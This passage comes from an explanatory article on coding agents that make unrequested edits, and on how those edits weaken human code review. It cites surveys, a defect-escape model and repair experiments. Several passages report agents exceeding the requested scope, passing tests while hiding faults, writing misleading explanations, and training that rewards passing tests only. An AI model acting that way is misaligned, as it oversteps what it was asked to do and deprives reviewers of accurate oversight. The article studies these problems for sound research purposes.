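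Newman and colleagues asked about whole pull requests that were unimportant or unnecessary, not about unrelated changes inside a pull request. Their question would not cover an agent that fixes the shipping rule correctly and also rewrites the loyalty function. One interviewee did describe this kind of addition, saying that language models tend to add things nobody needs yet. He asks authors whether they meant to include them, "and often the answer is no".

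In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), two developers said they felt they had to reread all of an agent's code after every round of corrections, because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere while fixing a problem. Even an agent that makes such changes only occasionally could therefore slow down the review of all its work.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked participants to imagine a refactor, a rewrite that is supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, which had passed the automatic tests. Refactors are a common kind of unrequested edit, though the study did not ask about whether anyone had requested this one. If a person had written it, 52.3% of participants said they would probably accept it without more explanation, compared with 19.7% if an AI had written it. This was the largest gap among eight kinds of change. The real difference may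 be smaller, because the AI question always came second and mentioned explanation from a human. What people say they would do may also differ from what they do when they are busy, and silent approvals were common at the customer-support company.

### AI review and the difficulty of keeping up

Most respondents in Newman and colleagues' survey liked AI review. Seventy-eight percent said it had improved the quality of their reviewing, and 4% said it had made it worse. Sixty-eight percent said it made them faster, and 11% said it made them slower. Yet people who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

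The researchers measured whether and how often respondents had used AI for review, and whether and how often they had seen AI comments on pull requests they reviewed. None of these four measures was associated with less difficulty or with a smaller increase in difficulty since code authors began using AI. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, with a correlation of 0.16.

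A heavy workload can lead people to adopt AI review, so this result does not show that AI review fails. One interviewee wrote his own review agent after realizing that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews. Suppose an overloaded reviewer's difficulty falls from 8 to 6 on a ten-point scale after she starts using AI, while a colleague who has fewer reviews and doesn't use AI stays at 4. AI has helped her, but a survey taken afterwards would still show more difficulty among AI users.

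There were also few non-users to compare, since 82% of respondents had used AI for review and only 1% had no experience of it. The question about change covered the period since code authors started using AI, not since the respondent started reviewing with it, so growth in the amount of code could hide a benefit from AI review. To measure the effect, the company could give AI review to randomly chosen teams first and compare them with teams still waiting for it.

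Newman and colleagues conclude that AI review alone is not enough to solve the problem. The overall figures support this better than the correlations do: nearly everyone at the company had access to AI review, yet most still found it hard to keep up. AI review may also create work. 28% found its comments difficult or time-consuming to verify at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that they had not read the pull request closely enough after relying on it.

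### What reviewers think helps

Respondents also chose up to two strategies that had helped most. Among the 14 strategies not specifically about AI review, the most popular was expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it, by hand or with a tool, which 27% chose. Explaining the author's intent and decisions came next at 26%, followed by documenting unwritten knowledge about the code at 19%.

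As a top choice, 11% picked blocking pull requests above a certain size or complexity. But only 18% had used this strategy or seen it used, compared with 41% for self-review, and people may be less likely to choose what they haven't tried. Its middling rank is therefore weak evidence against size limits.

For strategies involving AI review, the researchers used a Plackett–Luce model, which adjusts for the fact that people had experience of different options. It gives each strategy a worth *w*. If a person has a set of strategies to choose from, the probability that strategy *i* comes first is

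*w*ᵢ ÷ the sum of the worths in that set.

Having authors run an AI review before asking a person for one ranked first, with a worth of 0.29, and using several AI passes or agents ranked second, with 0.20. Someone familiar with only those two practices would therefore prefer the first with a probability of about 59% (0.29 ÷ 0.49).

Under the same method, no way of managing attention ranked clearly first. Being selective about what to examine within a pull request and setting aside more time for review both had a worth of 0.16, and most of the others were only slightly lower. These two could affect oversight very differently, since being selective means reading less of each diff, while having more time allows reviewers to read more.

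These rankings all measure opinion, and the survey did not test whether any strategy helped people find more defects. Reviewers also have a reason to favour strategies that give more work to authors. In the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 171 people proposed team rules for AI-written pull requests. Of these, 14% wanted rules to keep the diffs focused, and 36.8% wanted rules about when AI use is acceptable.

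### The causes developers propose

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected developers' explanations for what is happening to code review. They sampled 3,100 Reddit threads and web articles from 2025 and 2026, used language models to label the claims in them, and then built a causal model largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

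Many of the links involve review depth, meaning how much attention a reviewer gives a change. Developers report that agents produce more code, so reviewers have more to get through and they skim. The heavy load also tires reviewers, which makes them less willing to read carefully. Polished code makes them less wary, although suspicion of AI-written code can counteract this. When nobody can explain why the code is written as it is, the reviewer has to reconstruct its purpose and may have nothing to check it against. Shallow reviews leave people with a weaker understanding of the codebase, which makes their later reviews worse.

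None of the 17 propositions that Agarwal and colleagues single out for testing concerns the size of an individual diff or unrequested edits. They treat the total amount of code as the main driver. If that is right, leaving out unnecessary code would help more than splitting a diff.

The posts are useful for finding possible causes, but not for establishing how large or common an effect is, or whether it happened as described. Early adopters and companies selling review tools write a disproportionate share of them, and some may be AI-generated. Finding the same explanation in many posts is only weak confirmation, because developers read and repeat what others write. Agarwal and colleagues call their model a proposed theory that still needs testing.

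In GitHub data, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the share for human-written ones. This trend is contrary to some developers' prediction that people will stop reviewing agents' code. Much of the review came from the person who had asked the agent for the code, so whether it counts as independent depends on whether that person is considered the code's author.

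## How unrequested edits weaken a review

A person who asks an agent for a change knows its purpose and can compare the diff with the request. This works well when the diff contains only the requested change. The reviewer also has to decide whether to approve any unrequested edits, but has no request to compare them with.

### What the reviewer has to check

The reviewer has to check that the diff makes the requested change and that it changes nothing else. The second check takes only a moment for the online shop's two-line diff, but for the 11-line diff the owner has to read the old loyalty function, work out what the new one does and compare the two.

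The owner also has to guess why the agent rewrote the function. If the agent meant to tidy it without changing its results, the new 10 percent discount for five-year customers is a bug. If the agent concluded that these customers should have had the discount all along, the change is deliberate, and the owner has to decide whether to accept it. The request was about shipping, so it doesn't help the owner tell which is true. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, describe this as the general difficulty with large mixed patches, where reviewers must separate intended changes in behaviour from edits that should leave behaviour as it was.

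A reviewer has limited time and attention for a diff. Unrequested edits take some of both away from the requested lines, so the reviewer misses more of the defects in those lines. The unrequested edits may also contain defects, and the reviewer will miss some of those too.

### A model of the defects that escape

A simple model separates the two losses. Suppose the task needs *r* changed lines, with *a* defects per line on average. The agent adds *u* unrequested lines with *b* defects per line, so the full diff has *n* = *r* + *u* lines. Let *p*(*n*) be the detection rate in a diff of *n* lines. If the agent submits only the requested lines, the number of defects that escape is

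*a*·*r*·[1 − *p*(*r*)].

If it submits the full diff, the number is

(*a*·*r* + *b*·*u*)·[1 − *p*(*n*)].

Subtracting the first from the second gives the extra escaped defects:

*a*·*r*·[*p*(*r*) − *p*(*n*)] + *b*·*u*·[1 − *p*(*n*)].

The first term, lost attention, is the number of defects in the requested lines that the reviewer missed but would have caught in the shorter diff. The second term, added exposure, is the number of defects in the unrequested lines that the reviewer missed.

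For example, suppose the requested lines contain one defect on average (*a*·*r* = 1) and the unrequested lines contain half a defect (*b*·*u* = 0.5). The reviewer finds 76% of defects in the short diff and 36% in the long one, so the average number of missed defects rises from 0.24 to 0.96. Of the extra 0.72, 0.40 comes from missing more defects in the requested lines (lost attention) and 0.32 from missing defects in the unrequested lines (added exposure).

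This is an illustration, not an estimate. The defect counts are invented. The two detection rates come from the experiment by Baum and colleagues, who measured them for one type of bug in two different changes.

The table changes one assumption of the example at a time.

| Case | Lost attention | Added exposure | Extra escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Unrequested lines contain no defects | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
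| Nobody reviews either diff | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Detection stays at 76% in the longer diff | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Unrequested edits do harm even when they contain no defects, because the reviewer has to read them to find that out, which leaves less attention for the rest of the diff. If nobody reviews the code, this harm doesn't arise, and the only reason to keep diffs small is to avoid introducing defects. If reviewers catch the same share of defects at any diff size, extra edits don't make them miss more of the defects in the requested change, but they still miss some of the defects that the extra edits add.

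The boundary between the two terms is partly a convention. If the reviewer had kept finding 76% of defects, the extra lines would have let through only 0.12 defects. The other 0.20 of the exposure term arises only when the added defects combine with the lower detection rate. The formula attributes 0.40 of the 0.72 to weaker reviewing, but counting that 0.20 as lost attention would raise the share to 0.60. Any claim that minimality matters mainly for oversight, or mainly for correctness, depends a little on which term includes this overlap.

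The result depends much more on how far detection falls. If the same extra edits lowered detection only from 76% to 70%, 0.21 more defects would escape, just 0.06 of them because of lost attention. With these defect counts, lost attention causes more than half of the additional escapes only if detection falls below 52%. A few small unrequested edits would probably lower detection by much less than the example assumes.

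Counting defects also misses that people can lose control over what the software does even when the new code works as written. Let *v* be the number of unrequested changes in behaviour in a diff. If reviewers notice these as often as they notice defects, about *v*·[1 − *p*(*n*)] of them get through unseen. A minimal diff has *v* = 0, so none get through, however carelessly reviewers read it. Keeping diffs minimal can also help against changes that someone hides on purpose, because a reviewer who rarely sees unrequested edits has more reason to question one.

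### Some extra lines cost more than others

In the model, every line takes the same amount of attention. One way to correct this is to replace *n* with *r* + *w*·*u*, where *w* is the attention an average unrequested line takes relative to a requested one. *w* would be near 0 for formatting and could be above 1 for a rewritten rule.

Goel and colleagues found that most of the agents' extra edits on SWE-bench Verified were tests, and only 5% were comments and formatting. The added tests may save a reviewer work. When the researchers put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the patched code from 271 tasks, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, while the older tests in the same files caught 46%. If a reviewer can rely on such tests and read the rest of the diff less closely, *w* could be negative. But someone still has to check that the tests' expected results are correct. A new test requiring a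 10 percent discount after five years would pass, and it would make the shop owner's problem harder to see.

Goel and colleagues ran short scripts with and without each unneeded block of code and found that 89% of the blocks changed what the program did. Some made it raise or suppress an error on inputs close to those used in the tests. The remaining 11% were redundant checks with no effect. Goel and colleagues conclude that reviewers can't skip unneeded code.

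The agents' own tests also offered less protection in unneeded code, where they caught 31% of the artificial bugs, compared with 73% in needed code. Some gap is expected, because a block counts as unneeded when the task's tests pass without it, and the agents' tests probably check much of the same behaviour. Still, the tests are weakest in the part of the diff where the request doesn't help the reviewer either.

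Zhu and colleagues had a language model label 530 bug repairs written by five leading models. All the repairs passed the tests but changed far more code than the bug required. About 64% added broad validation or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task from scratch instead of patching the existing code. In 35%, the repair changed the function's outputs or side effects, which a reviewer who trusted the passing tests would have missed.

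### Objections to the model

Some unrequested edits repair defects that were already in the code. If they remove *f* defects on average, the increase in escaped defects is smaller by *f*, and in the example they would have to remove 0.72 defects on average to cancel the increase. It is unclear how often unrequested edits do this, and there is some evidence of the opposite. *PreciseCoder* (2026) found that when training rewards a model only for passing tests, the model becomes increasingly prone to "fix" code that had no bug.

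Reviewers might also spend more time on a longer diff. The detection rate would then depend on time as well as size, and if reviewers added enough time to keep it constant, unrequested edits would lengthen reviews without letting more defects through. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, participants spent extra minutes on the large diffs, but their detection rate still fell. At work, reviewers may also take the extra minutes from the next pull request in the queue, and the model would not include that loss of attention.

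A reviewer can also refuse the extra edits. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an unreliable test only needed a longer timeout. The agent added so much defensive code that a maintainer told it to "limit the changes to absolute minimum" and had the additions removed. The unrequested edits added a round of review, but no defects escaped because of them.

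Tian and colleagues describe another case in which an agent asked to remove three lines of unused code produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files. Hardly anyone would approve that by accident. A 40-line diff for a fix that needed only 10 lines is probably riskier, because its length looks reasonable to a reviewer who hasn't already worked out the fix.

Finally, an agent could explain the purpose of its extra edits, which the request doesn't give. Goel and colleagues tried something similar by asking models to justify every block of their final diffs and drop any they couldn't justify. About 66% of the dropped blocks were unneeded, but the models dropped only 36% of the unneeded blocks and defended the rest.

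A plausible explanation can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues studied a patch in which an agent working on poethepoet, a tool for running project tasks, mistakenly deleted code that put line breaks at the end of the help text. Eight previously passing tests then failed. A second agent later sorted the patch into parts and wrote a message for each, describing the deleted line breaks as "redundant". A third agent, assigned to repair the fault, found the deletion and several times proposed restoring the code. But it kept returning to the message, wondered whether the tests were wrong instead, and ran out of steps without changing anything. On its next attempt it had the same doubts but made the repair. The experiment didn't include human reviewers, who might have been quicker to dismiss the message.

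### Evidence from tangled changes

Programmers mixed unrelated changes long before agents did. In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, Herzig and Zeller found that up to 15% of bug fixes in five open-source Java projects consisted of several tangled changes. An extended version of the study, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, gives a range of 7% to 20%. Tangling also causes trouble after the merge, because anyone who traces a bug through the project's history will blame unrelated files that were edited in the same fix. Herzig and Zeller estimate that, on average, at least 16.6% of source files are wrongly linked to bug reports.

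The mixing looks much greater line by line. For *A fine-grained data set and analysis of tangling in bug fixing commits*, four people labelled each changed line in a set of bug fixes. Only an estimated 17% to 32% of the changes repaired the bug itself. In production code, which excludes tests and documentation, the share was 66% to 87%, so 13% to 34% of the changes there did something else. Herzig and Zeller's figures are lower partly because they count whole fixes that serve several purposes, and a fix that includes its own tests and documentation still has one purpose.

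Studies disagree about whether this mixing hurts reviewers. Tao and Kim showed students a tangled change either whole or as separate groups of related edits. According to Jiang and colleagues, the students answered review questions more accurately when the edits were grouped. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* reports that Barnett and colleagues tested a tool that splits changes automatically and found that people understood the split changes better. The paper's own experiment found no gain in defects detected. These results can all be true, because someone can understand better what each part of a change is for and still overlook the same bugs.

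All three studies split up mixed changes but kept *n* the same. Leaving out an unrequested edit avoids the mixing and also lowers *n*, so under the model it should help at least as much as splitting does, provided the edit wasn't useful.

Splitting an agent's patch afterwards is also difficult. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a patch that replaces one storage option with another in a list and changes the default setting to match. If a tool puts these two edits into separate steps, the program fails after the first step, whichever edit comes first. In their tests on 131 patches by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent, existing methods left between 21% and 37% of the patches with at least one step after which the code wouldn't run. Their own method avoided this by checking the code after every step and regrouping edits where necessary. It split the typical patch into eight parts.

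They then gave the split patches to other agents that had to repair faults the patches had caused. In the main test, the success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for another. Of four other models, two did better, one did the same and one did slightly worse. The agents also received a hint about which part had probably caused the fault, so the hint may have contributed as much to the gains as the splitting did. Jiang and colleagues say that any benefit to human reviewers remains to be tested.

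### How often agents make unrequested edits

Agents don't clearly make more unrequested edits than people. Tian and colleagues looked for refactorings in patches for 128 Java bug reports and feature requests, none of which was mainly a request to refactor. They found at least one refactoring in 21% of 3,691 agent patches and in 37% of the human developers' patches. Agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch, and developers averaged 1.75.

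In 11% of the comparisons, the agent refactored where the developer had not, and in 26% the developer refactored where the agent had not. Some of this refactoring was necessary, since a good fix sometimes requires restructuring, and that may be part of the reason developers did more of it. The agents also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some of their patches did not solve the issue.

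Goel and colleagues tested newer models and included only patches that solved the task. They counted a block of code as unneeded if the task's tests passed without it. In the average agent patch, 11% of blocks were unneeded on SWE-bench Verified and 20% on DeepSWE, compared with 14% and 22% in developers' patches. Under a stricter check that also looks at behaviour, agents on SWE-bench Verified went from 2.3 percentage points better than developers to 4.5 points worse. However, this check favours developers, because it counts a block as needed if it has the same effect on behaviour as the developer's own patch. Together, the two results don't settle whether agents or people add more unneeded code.

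Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved about the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. If 89% of each model's unneeded blocks changed the code's behaviour, as in the whole sample, a reviewer would face about one unrequested behaviour change per task from Gemini and one every three tasks from Sonnet. Some of these changes would be welcome, but the reviewer would still have to find each one to know which.

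These edits are often in places the reviewer has little reason to look. About 18% of the agents' code blocks were outside every function that the developer had changed for the same task. A reviewer also can't find most of the unneeded code by scanning for leftovers such as forgotten print statements. Goel and colleagues traced each block back to the step in which the agent wrote it, and only 4% of the unneeded code came from debugging or exploring. Agents wrote most of the rest as part of the fix itself.

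Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025, *Agentic Refactoring*) found 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits that agents made to public Java projects. About 63% were in commits with refactoring as a stated purpose, and the other 37% accompanied other work. Some of that 37% were probably unrequested, but the study didn't compare the changes with what people had asked for.

The highest rates of unrequested edits come from tests on short programs with known bugs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures edit precision, which is roughly the share of changed lines that a successful repair needed. All nine models in the main test were instructed to change as little as possible, but none scored above 72% for precision. GPT-5.1-Codex, an older OpenAI model, scored 40%, although it passed the tests on 76% of the programs. Letting models run the tests and try again didn't make them more precise.

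Edits that fail to repair a bug also lower precision, even when they target the requested fix, so it doesn't follow that 60% of the lines GPT-5.1-Codex changed were unrequested. The benchmark left out 1,838 of its original 7,589 programs because at least seven of the nine models had repaired them perfectly, so the scores are lower than they would have been on the full set.

The unit of counting explains some of the gap between these results and those of Goel and colleagues. If an agent rewrites ten consecutive lines to correct one operator, Goel and colleagues count one necessary block, while a line-based measure counts up to nine unnecessary lines. The reviewer has to read all ten lines, so the share of unnecessary blocks can understate the burden on reviewers.

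Agents can learn to make fewer of these edits. Zhu and colleagues measured excess edits on a scale where 0 is the minimal repair. In their tests, a small model rewarded only for correct repairs had an average excess of 0.189. When the reward also penalized unnecessary changes, the excess fell to 0.050. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible also helped. Across 50 combinations of models and settings, this request reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, which still leaves about two thirds of the excess for the reviewer to read.

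## Whether smaller diffs are also more correct

Leaving out unrequested edits gives a reviewer less to read and may also avoid bugs. The usual argument, that large changes cause more trouble than small ones, combines three separate questions: whether larger changes contain more defects in total, whether they contain more defects per line, and whether removing the unrequested edits from a particular solution makes it more correct.

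Suppose that 100-line changes contain one defect on average and 500-line changes contain three. The longer changes have more defects per change but fewer per line. Neither fact shows whether removing 20 unrequested lines from a particular 100-line change would make it more correct. Those lines might contain a defect, be unrelated to any defect, or fix an older one.

### Predicting defects from the size of a change

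Researchers have tried to predict which changes will introduce defects, so that teams can check those changes first. Mockus and Weiss did this for the software of the 5ESS telephone switch, using measures such as the number of lines added and files modified. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) reports that Mockus and Weiss found that risk was related to the number of subsystems a change touched and was lower when the programmer had more experience.

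Kamei and colleagues studied more than 250,000 changes in six open-source and five commercial projects. For most projects, they identified the changes that had introduced defects with SZZ, the algorithm that Kononenko and colleagues used at Mozilla. They built a model to predict which changes would introduce defects, starting from 14 properties of each change that covered its size, spread across files, purpose, history and author. The model flagged 64% of the changes that had introduced a defect, but only 34% of the changes it flagged had introduced one.

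Size was one of the main predictors of whether a change would introduce at least one defect. The risk rose with the number of files changed and with the number of lines added relative to the length of the files. The model did not use the raw number of added lines, so its results don't show how much risk each extra line adds.

The results per line are harder to interpret. Kamei and colleagues calculated how many defect-introducing changes a team would catch if it could review only a fifth of all modified lines. If the team started with the changes most likely to contain a defect, it would catch 5% of them in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones. If it picked changes at random, it would catch 20%. The riskiest changes were presumably long, so the team would reach its line limit after reviewing only a few. If it ranked changes by risk per modified line instead, it would catch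 28% in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones.

The model recorded only whether a change had introduced any defect, not how many, so this result doesn't show that small changes contain more defects per line. Suppose all code contains one defect per hundred lines. A 10-line change then has about a 10% chance of containing a defect, or 1% per line, while a 1,000-line change is almost certain to contain one, which works out to 0.1% per line. The longer change looks ten times safer per line even though both have the same defect rate.

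Task difficulty also makes the link between size and defects hard to interpret. Adding a payment method to the online shop takes more lines than correcting a typo, and there is more to get wrong. If an agent renames 50 variables while correcting the typo, the diff is as long as one for a small new feature but probably less risky. Kamei and colleagues found that in some projects, changes by more experienced developers were more likely to introduce defects. They cite a suggestion by Mockus that such developers work on the more complex parts of a system. Difficult work can make long diffs look harmful in the same way.

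A short diff can also be wrong. The defect-introducing changes that the model missed often touched few files. In the open-source projects, changes that fixed a defect were riskier than other changes. Kamei and colleagues also cite a study by Yin and others of four operating systems, in which 14.8% to 24.2% of fixes were wrong and affected users.

Graves, Karr and colleagues used a software system's history up to March 1994 to predict the faults that appeared in its modules over the next two years. Once they accounted for how many times people had changed a module, its number of lines did not improve the predictions. This is a reason to leave working code alone, but the modules that people change often may also be the ones that handle the hardest tasks.

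Analyzing records of past changes can't remove this problem. It applies both to Mozilla, where risk rose with diff size, and to the customer-support company, where the share of changes that were reverted stayed flat while diffs grew. Comparing several solutions to the same task gives better evidence.

### How a small patch can hide a fault

Research on automated program repair has dealt with this question for years. A repair program searches for a change, or patch, that makes a failing test pass. Researchers call the patch plausible if it passes the tests, and correct only if it fixes the fault. *PreciseCoder* notes that work from 2015 and 2016 had established that patches can pass the tests without being correct. A patch that passes the tests but doesn't fix the fault can be very short.

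For example, the online shop has one lamp left, and a customer orders two. The website accepts the order and then shows "-1" as the number in stock. The owner asks an agent to stop the page from showing negative stock. One agent adds a single line:

```
 def stock_shown(item):
+    if stock[item] < 0: return 0
     return stock[item]
```

Another agent notices that neither the web orders nor the phone orders check the stock, and moves the job into a shared function:

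```
+def reserve(item, quantity):
+    if quantity > stock[item]:
+        return False
+    stock[item] -= quantity
+    return True
+
 def web_order(item, quantity):
-    stock[item] -= quantity
-    return True
+    return reserve(item, quantity)

 def phone_order(item, quantity):
-    stock[item] -= quantity
-    return True
+    return reserve(item, quantity)
```

Both diffs pass a test that orders two lamps on the website and checks that the page shows no negative number. With the one-line guard, though, the shop still sells lamps it doesn't have, and the owner no longer sees the negative number that revealed the problem. The 12-line diff rejects the order, so only it would pass a second test checking that `web_order` returns `False` when there are too few lamps.

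Measures of unneeded code can be wrong here in the same way. If the only test uses the website, Goel and colleagues' method would count the change to `phone_order` as excess, because the test would still pass with the old version restored. But that change prevents the same fault for customers who order by phone.

Large diffs can also hide faults, because the broad validation and fallbacks that models often add can work like this guard. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 fixed two small bugs in a word-counting program but also hard-coded a list of common words to use when the normal list is unavailable. If the normal list goes missing, the program may carry on with the wrong one without anyone noticing.

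### Asking models to change less

In the largest test of an instruction to edit less, by Zhu and colleagues, the instruction reduced excess edits by about a third and made the repairs slightly more correct. Across 50 combinations of models and settings, the average share of 400 repair tasks solved rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.1 points for the gain. The share rose in 40 of the 50 combinations, and the effect ranged from a gain of 10.3 points for Kimi K2.5 without extended reasoning to a loss of 4.0 points for Magistral Medium.

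A model that rewrites a function has more chances to break something that already worked, which may explain the gain. But the test also favours this instruction, because Zhu and colleagues planted the bugs in correct functions, so nearly all of the original code was worth keeping. In a program with a faulty design, like the shop's stock system, the same instruction could preserve the fault.

The instruction that produced the smallest repairs did not produce the most correct ones. Zhu and colleagues tested several instructions on Qwen3-14B, which solved 79.0% of the tasks without any. When they limited the model to three edited lines, its edits were the smallest, but it solved only 79.3%. When they told it to locate the bug before fixing it, it solved 81.3%, and its edits exceeded the minimum by about twice as much.

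Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, got mixed results from a similar instruction. They gave four models 164 bugs in Python and 352 in Verilog, a hardware description language. The pass rate rose in four of the eight comparisons and fell in the other four. On the Verilog tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 56.7% to 68.0%, while GPT-4 dropped from 69.5% to 56.0% even though far more of its repairs were as small as the reference repair. Both models are old. *PAFT* (2026) found that asking a 6.7-billion-parameter model for minimal changes did not reliably limit its edits when it fixed real Java bugs.

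### Training models to change less

Several groups have instead trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts repairs and is rewarded for good ones. They compared a reward for passing the tests with one that also favours small or precise edits. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, *PreciseCoder* covers the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models, and Ke and colleagues trained the two Qwen2.5-Coder models. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the tests-only reward. A "concise" repair passes the tests and changes no more than the reference repair.

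| Model | Tasks | Pass rate | Size of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Python, types of bug not seen in training | 73.5% → 78.2% | excess 0.189 → 0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Python, single-line bugs | 55.1% → 55.3% | 13.8 → 3.0 lines |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Python, single-line bugs | 63.9% → 62.5% | 11.9 → 3.0 lines |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Python, single-line bugs | 76.3% → 79.3% | 7.9 → 2.6 lines |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Python | 80.5% → 79.1% | 34% → 68% concise |
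| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Python | 89.8% → 91.2% | 47% → 82% concise |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Verilog | 47.9% → 52.6% | 19% → 37% concise |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Verilog | 68.4% → 68.7% | 8% → 68% concise |

The edits became much smaller in every row, while the pass rate changed by between −1.5 and +4.7 points. The last row is the most informative because the share of concise repairs rose eightfold and the pass rate hardly changed. If unnecessary edits had been causing many of the test failures, the pass rate should have risen clearly. The larger edits could still have contained bugs that the tests missed, so the result applies only to failures that tests can detect.

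*PreciseCoder* also compares large and small solutions to the same task, which controls for task difficulty. Before any of this training, the 4B and 9B models each made 16 attempts at every training task. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation between making a smaller edit and passing the tests was 0.13 for one model and 0.14 for the other. Smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass the tests, but a correlation this low means edit size accounts for only about 2% of the variation in passing.

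A reward for small edits can teach a model to edit less without making it better at finding bugs. *PreciseCoder* tested the method of Ke and colleagues, which penalizes the number of edited lines. The pass rate fell from 55.1% to 53.3% for the 4B model and from 63.9% to 59.3% for the 9B model, but rose by one point for the 27B model. *PreciseCoder*'s own reward credits only lines that the tests show are part of a working repair. At all three sizes, it kept the pass rate about level or improved it.

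Zhu and colleagues give the clearest example of a model whose diffs are small but often wrong. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B to imitate minimal repairs directly. It solved 93.2% of tasks with familiar types of bug but only 45.8% of tasks with new types. Its successful repairs of the new bugs changed even fewer tokens, on average, than the known minimal repairs, so a ranking by diff size would have put it first.

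Training models to make small edits showed no gain in correctness on real bugs. On single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults from Java projects, the 4B model's pass rate fell from 7.4% to 7.0% after training, and the 14B model's fell from 14.9% to 14.5%. The 4B model's edits shrank by about a third. Both models repaired so few bugs that the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

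### Edits to code with nothing wrong

In these experiments, a model's changes combine a necessary repair with unnecessary edits, so it is hard to tell which caused a failure. *PreciseCoder* avoids this problem in one test by prompting models to fix 1,512 programs that are already correct, so every change is unnecessary.

GPT-5.6 Sol left 48.0% of the programs unchanged, and 9.3% of its outputs failed the tests. If all the failures were in programs it had edited, it broke about 18% of those. The same calculation gives 19% to 36% for two DeepSeek models and a Qwen model. Unneeded edits to working code therefore often break it, at least when a model makes them while looking for a bug. Renaming a variable alongside a real fix is probably much safer, because the rename isn't meant to change what the program does.

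Models that left more correct programs unchanged did not always break fewer of them. At 9B, the model trained only to pass tests left 30.7% of the correct programs unchanged and broke 11.4%, while the model trained for precise edits left 51.6% unchanged and broke 11.8%. At the other two sizes, the model trained for precise edits broke fewer programs, 13.5% compared with 17.8% at 4B and 11.1% compared with 12.6% at 27B. Some of the edits that this training prevented may have been harmless.

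### What maintainers object to

Tests don't measure everything that matters in a patch. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 pull requests by AI agents. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of these. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code. Adjusted for that baseline, their acceptance rate for agent patches that passed the tests was roughly half.

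METR's results don't show how often maintainers rejected a patch for changing too much. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Verbose code counted as poor quality, along with bad style and departures from the project's standards. Unrelated edits that broke nothing had no separate category.

METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models it tested. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort made the largest excess edits of all 50 settings. Excess edits may have contributed to its weaker code quality, but the two studies used different tasks, and GPT-5's patches may have had other faults of style. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of the agents could revise a patch after feedback, as a human author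 would.

Rejections on GitHub provide little more evidence about excess change. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 2.2% of rejected agent pull requests had aimed at the wrong problem or proposed unnecessary changes. That category covers whole pull requests that nobody needed, so it would not include a useful fix with unrequested edits around it. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) sorts rejected bug fixes by 14 reasons. For example, 21 pull requests failed automated checks, and in 23 the agent or its provider failed, for instance by hitting a usage limit.

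Records like these probably undercount excess change. A maintainer who likes the fix can ask the agent to remove the rest, as happened with the unreliable test that Tian and colleagues describe, so the pull request isn't rejected. A maintainer who dislikes a long diff may also leave it unreviewed. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), inactivity by the author or the community was the reason for 32.1% of rejections of pull requests by the agent Devin. Some of those pull requests may have been too long for anyone to want to review, but the inactivity label doesn't show which ones.

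### Safeguard or convenience

Some people see minimal diffs as a safeguard because tests don't cover all of a program's behaviour. Existing code has often run for years, and other programs may depend on details that nobody wrote down. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a program that logs processor use as one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the program's bugs and passed the tests, but its version collected the measurements and wrote them as a single list. Any program that reads the log line by line could then fail. A minimal repair would have kept the format, even with no sign that other programs depended on it.

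The opposing view is that keeping diffs minimal mostly helps reviewers and can be bad for the code. A team that rewards the shortest diff will tend to get the one-line guard in the stock example. After several such guards, the shop's website never shows an error even though its database is often wrong. A program's structure also tends to decay as people change it over the years, which makes later changes more error-prone, so somebody eventually has to restructure it. Human developers seem to do this more than agents, judging by the patches that Tian and colleagues compared.

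The experiments on editing less can't test this objection, because a small repair is the right fix for all their tasks. Zhu and colleagues explicitly leave out restructuring and new features, where a developer may want a broad rewrite. The tests also run only once, right after the repair, so they don't measure whether a change prevents later bugs.

Part of the disagreement is about what the task needs. The shared `reserve` function is an unrequested edit if the shop owner only wanted the page to stop showing negative numbers, but it is the smallest fix if the owner wanted the shop to stop selling lamps it doesn't have. The guard doesn't fix that second problem. An agent that finds the deeper fault can report it and ask what to do, or submit the restructuring as a separate pull request. The owner then knows about the fault and can decide whether to accept the change, rather than receiving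 a rewrite with no explanation. This works less well when the agent runs overnight with nobody to ask.

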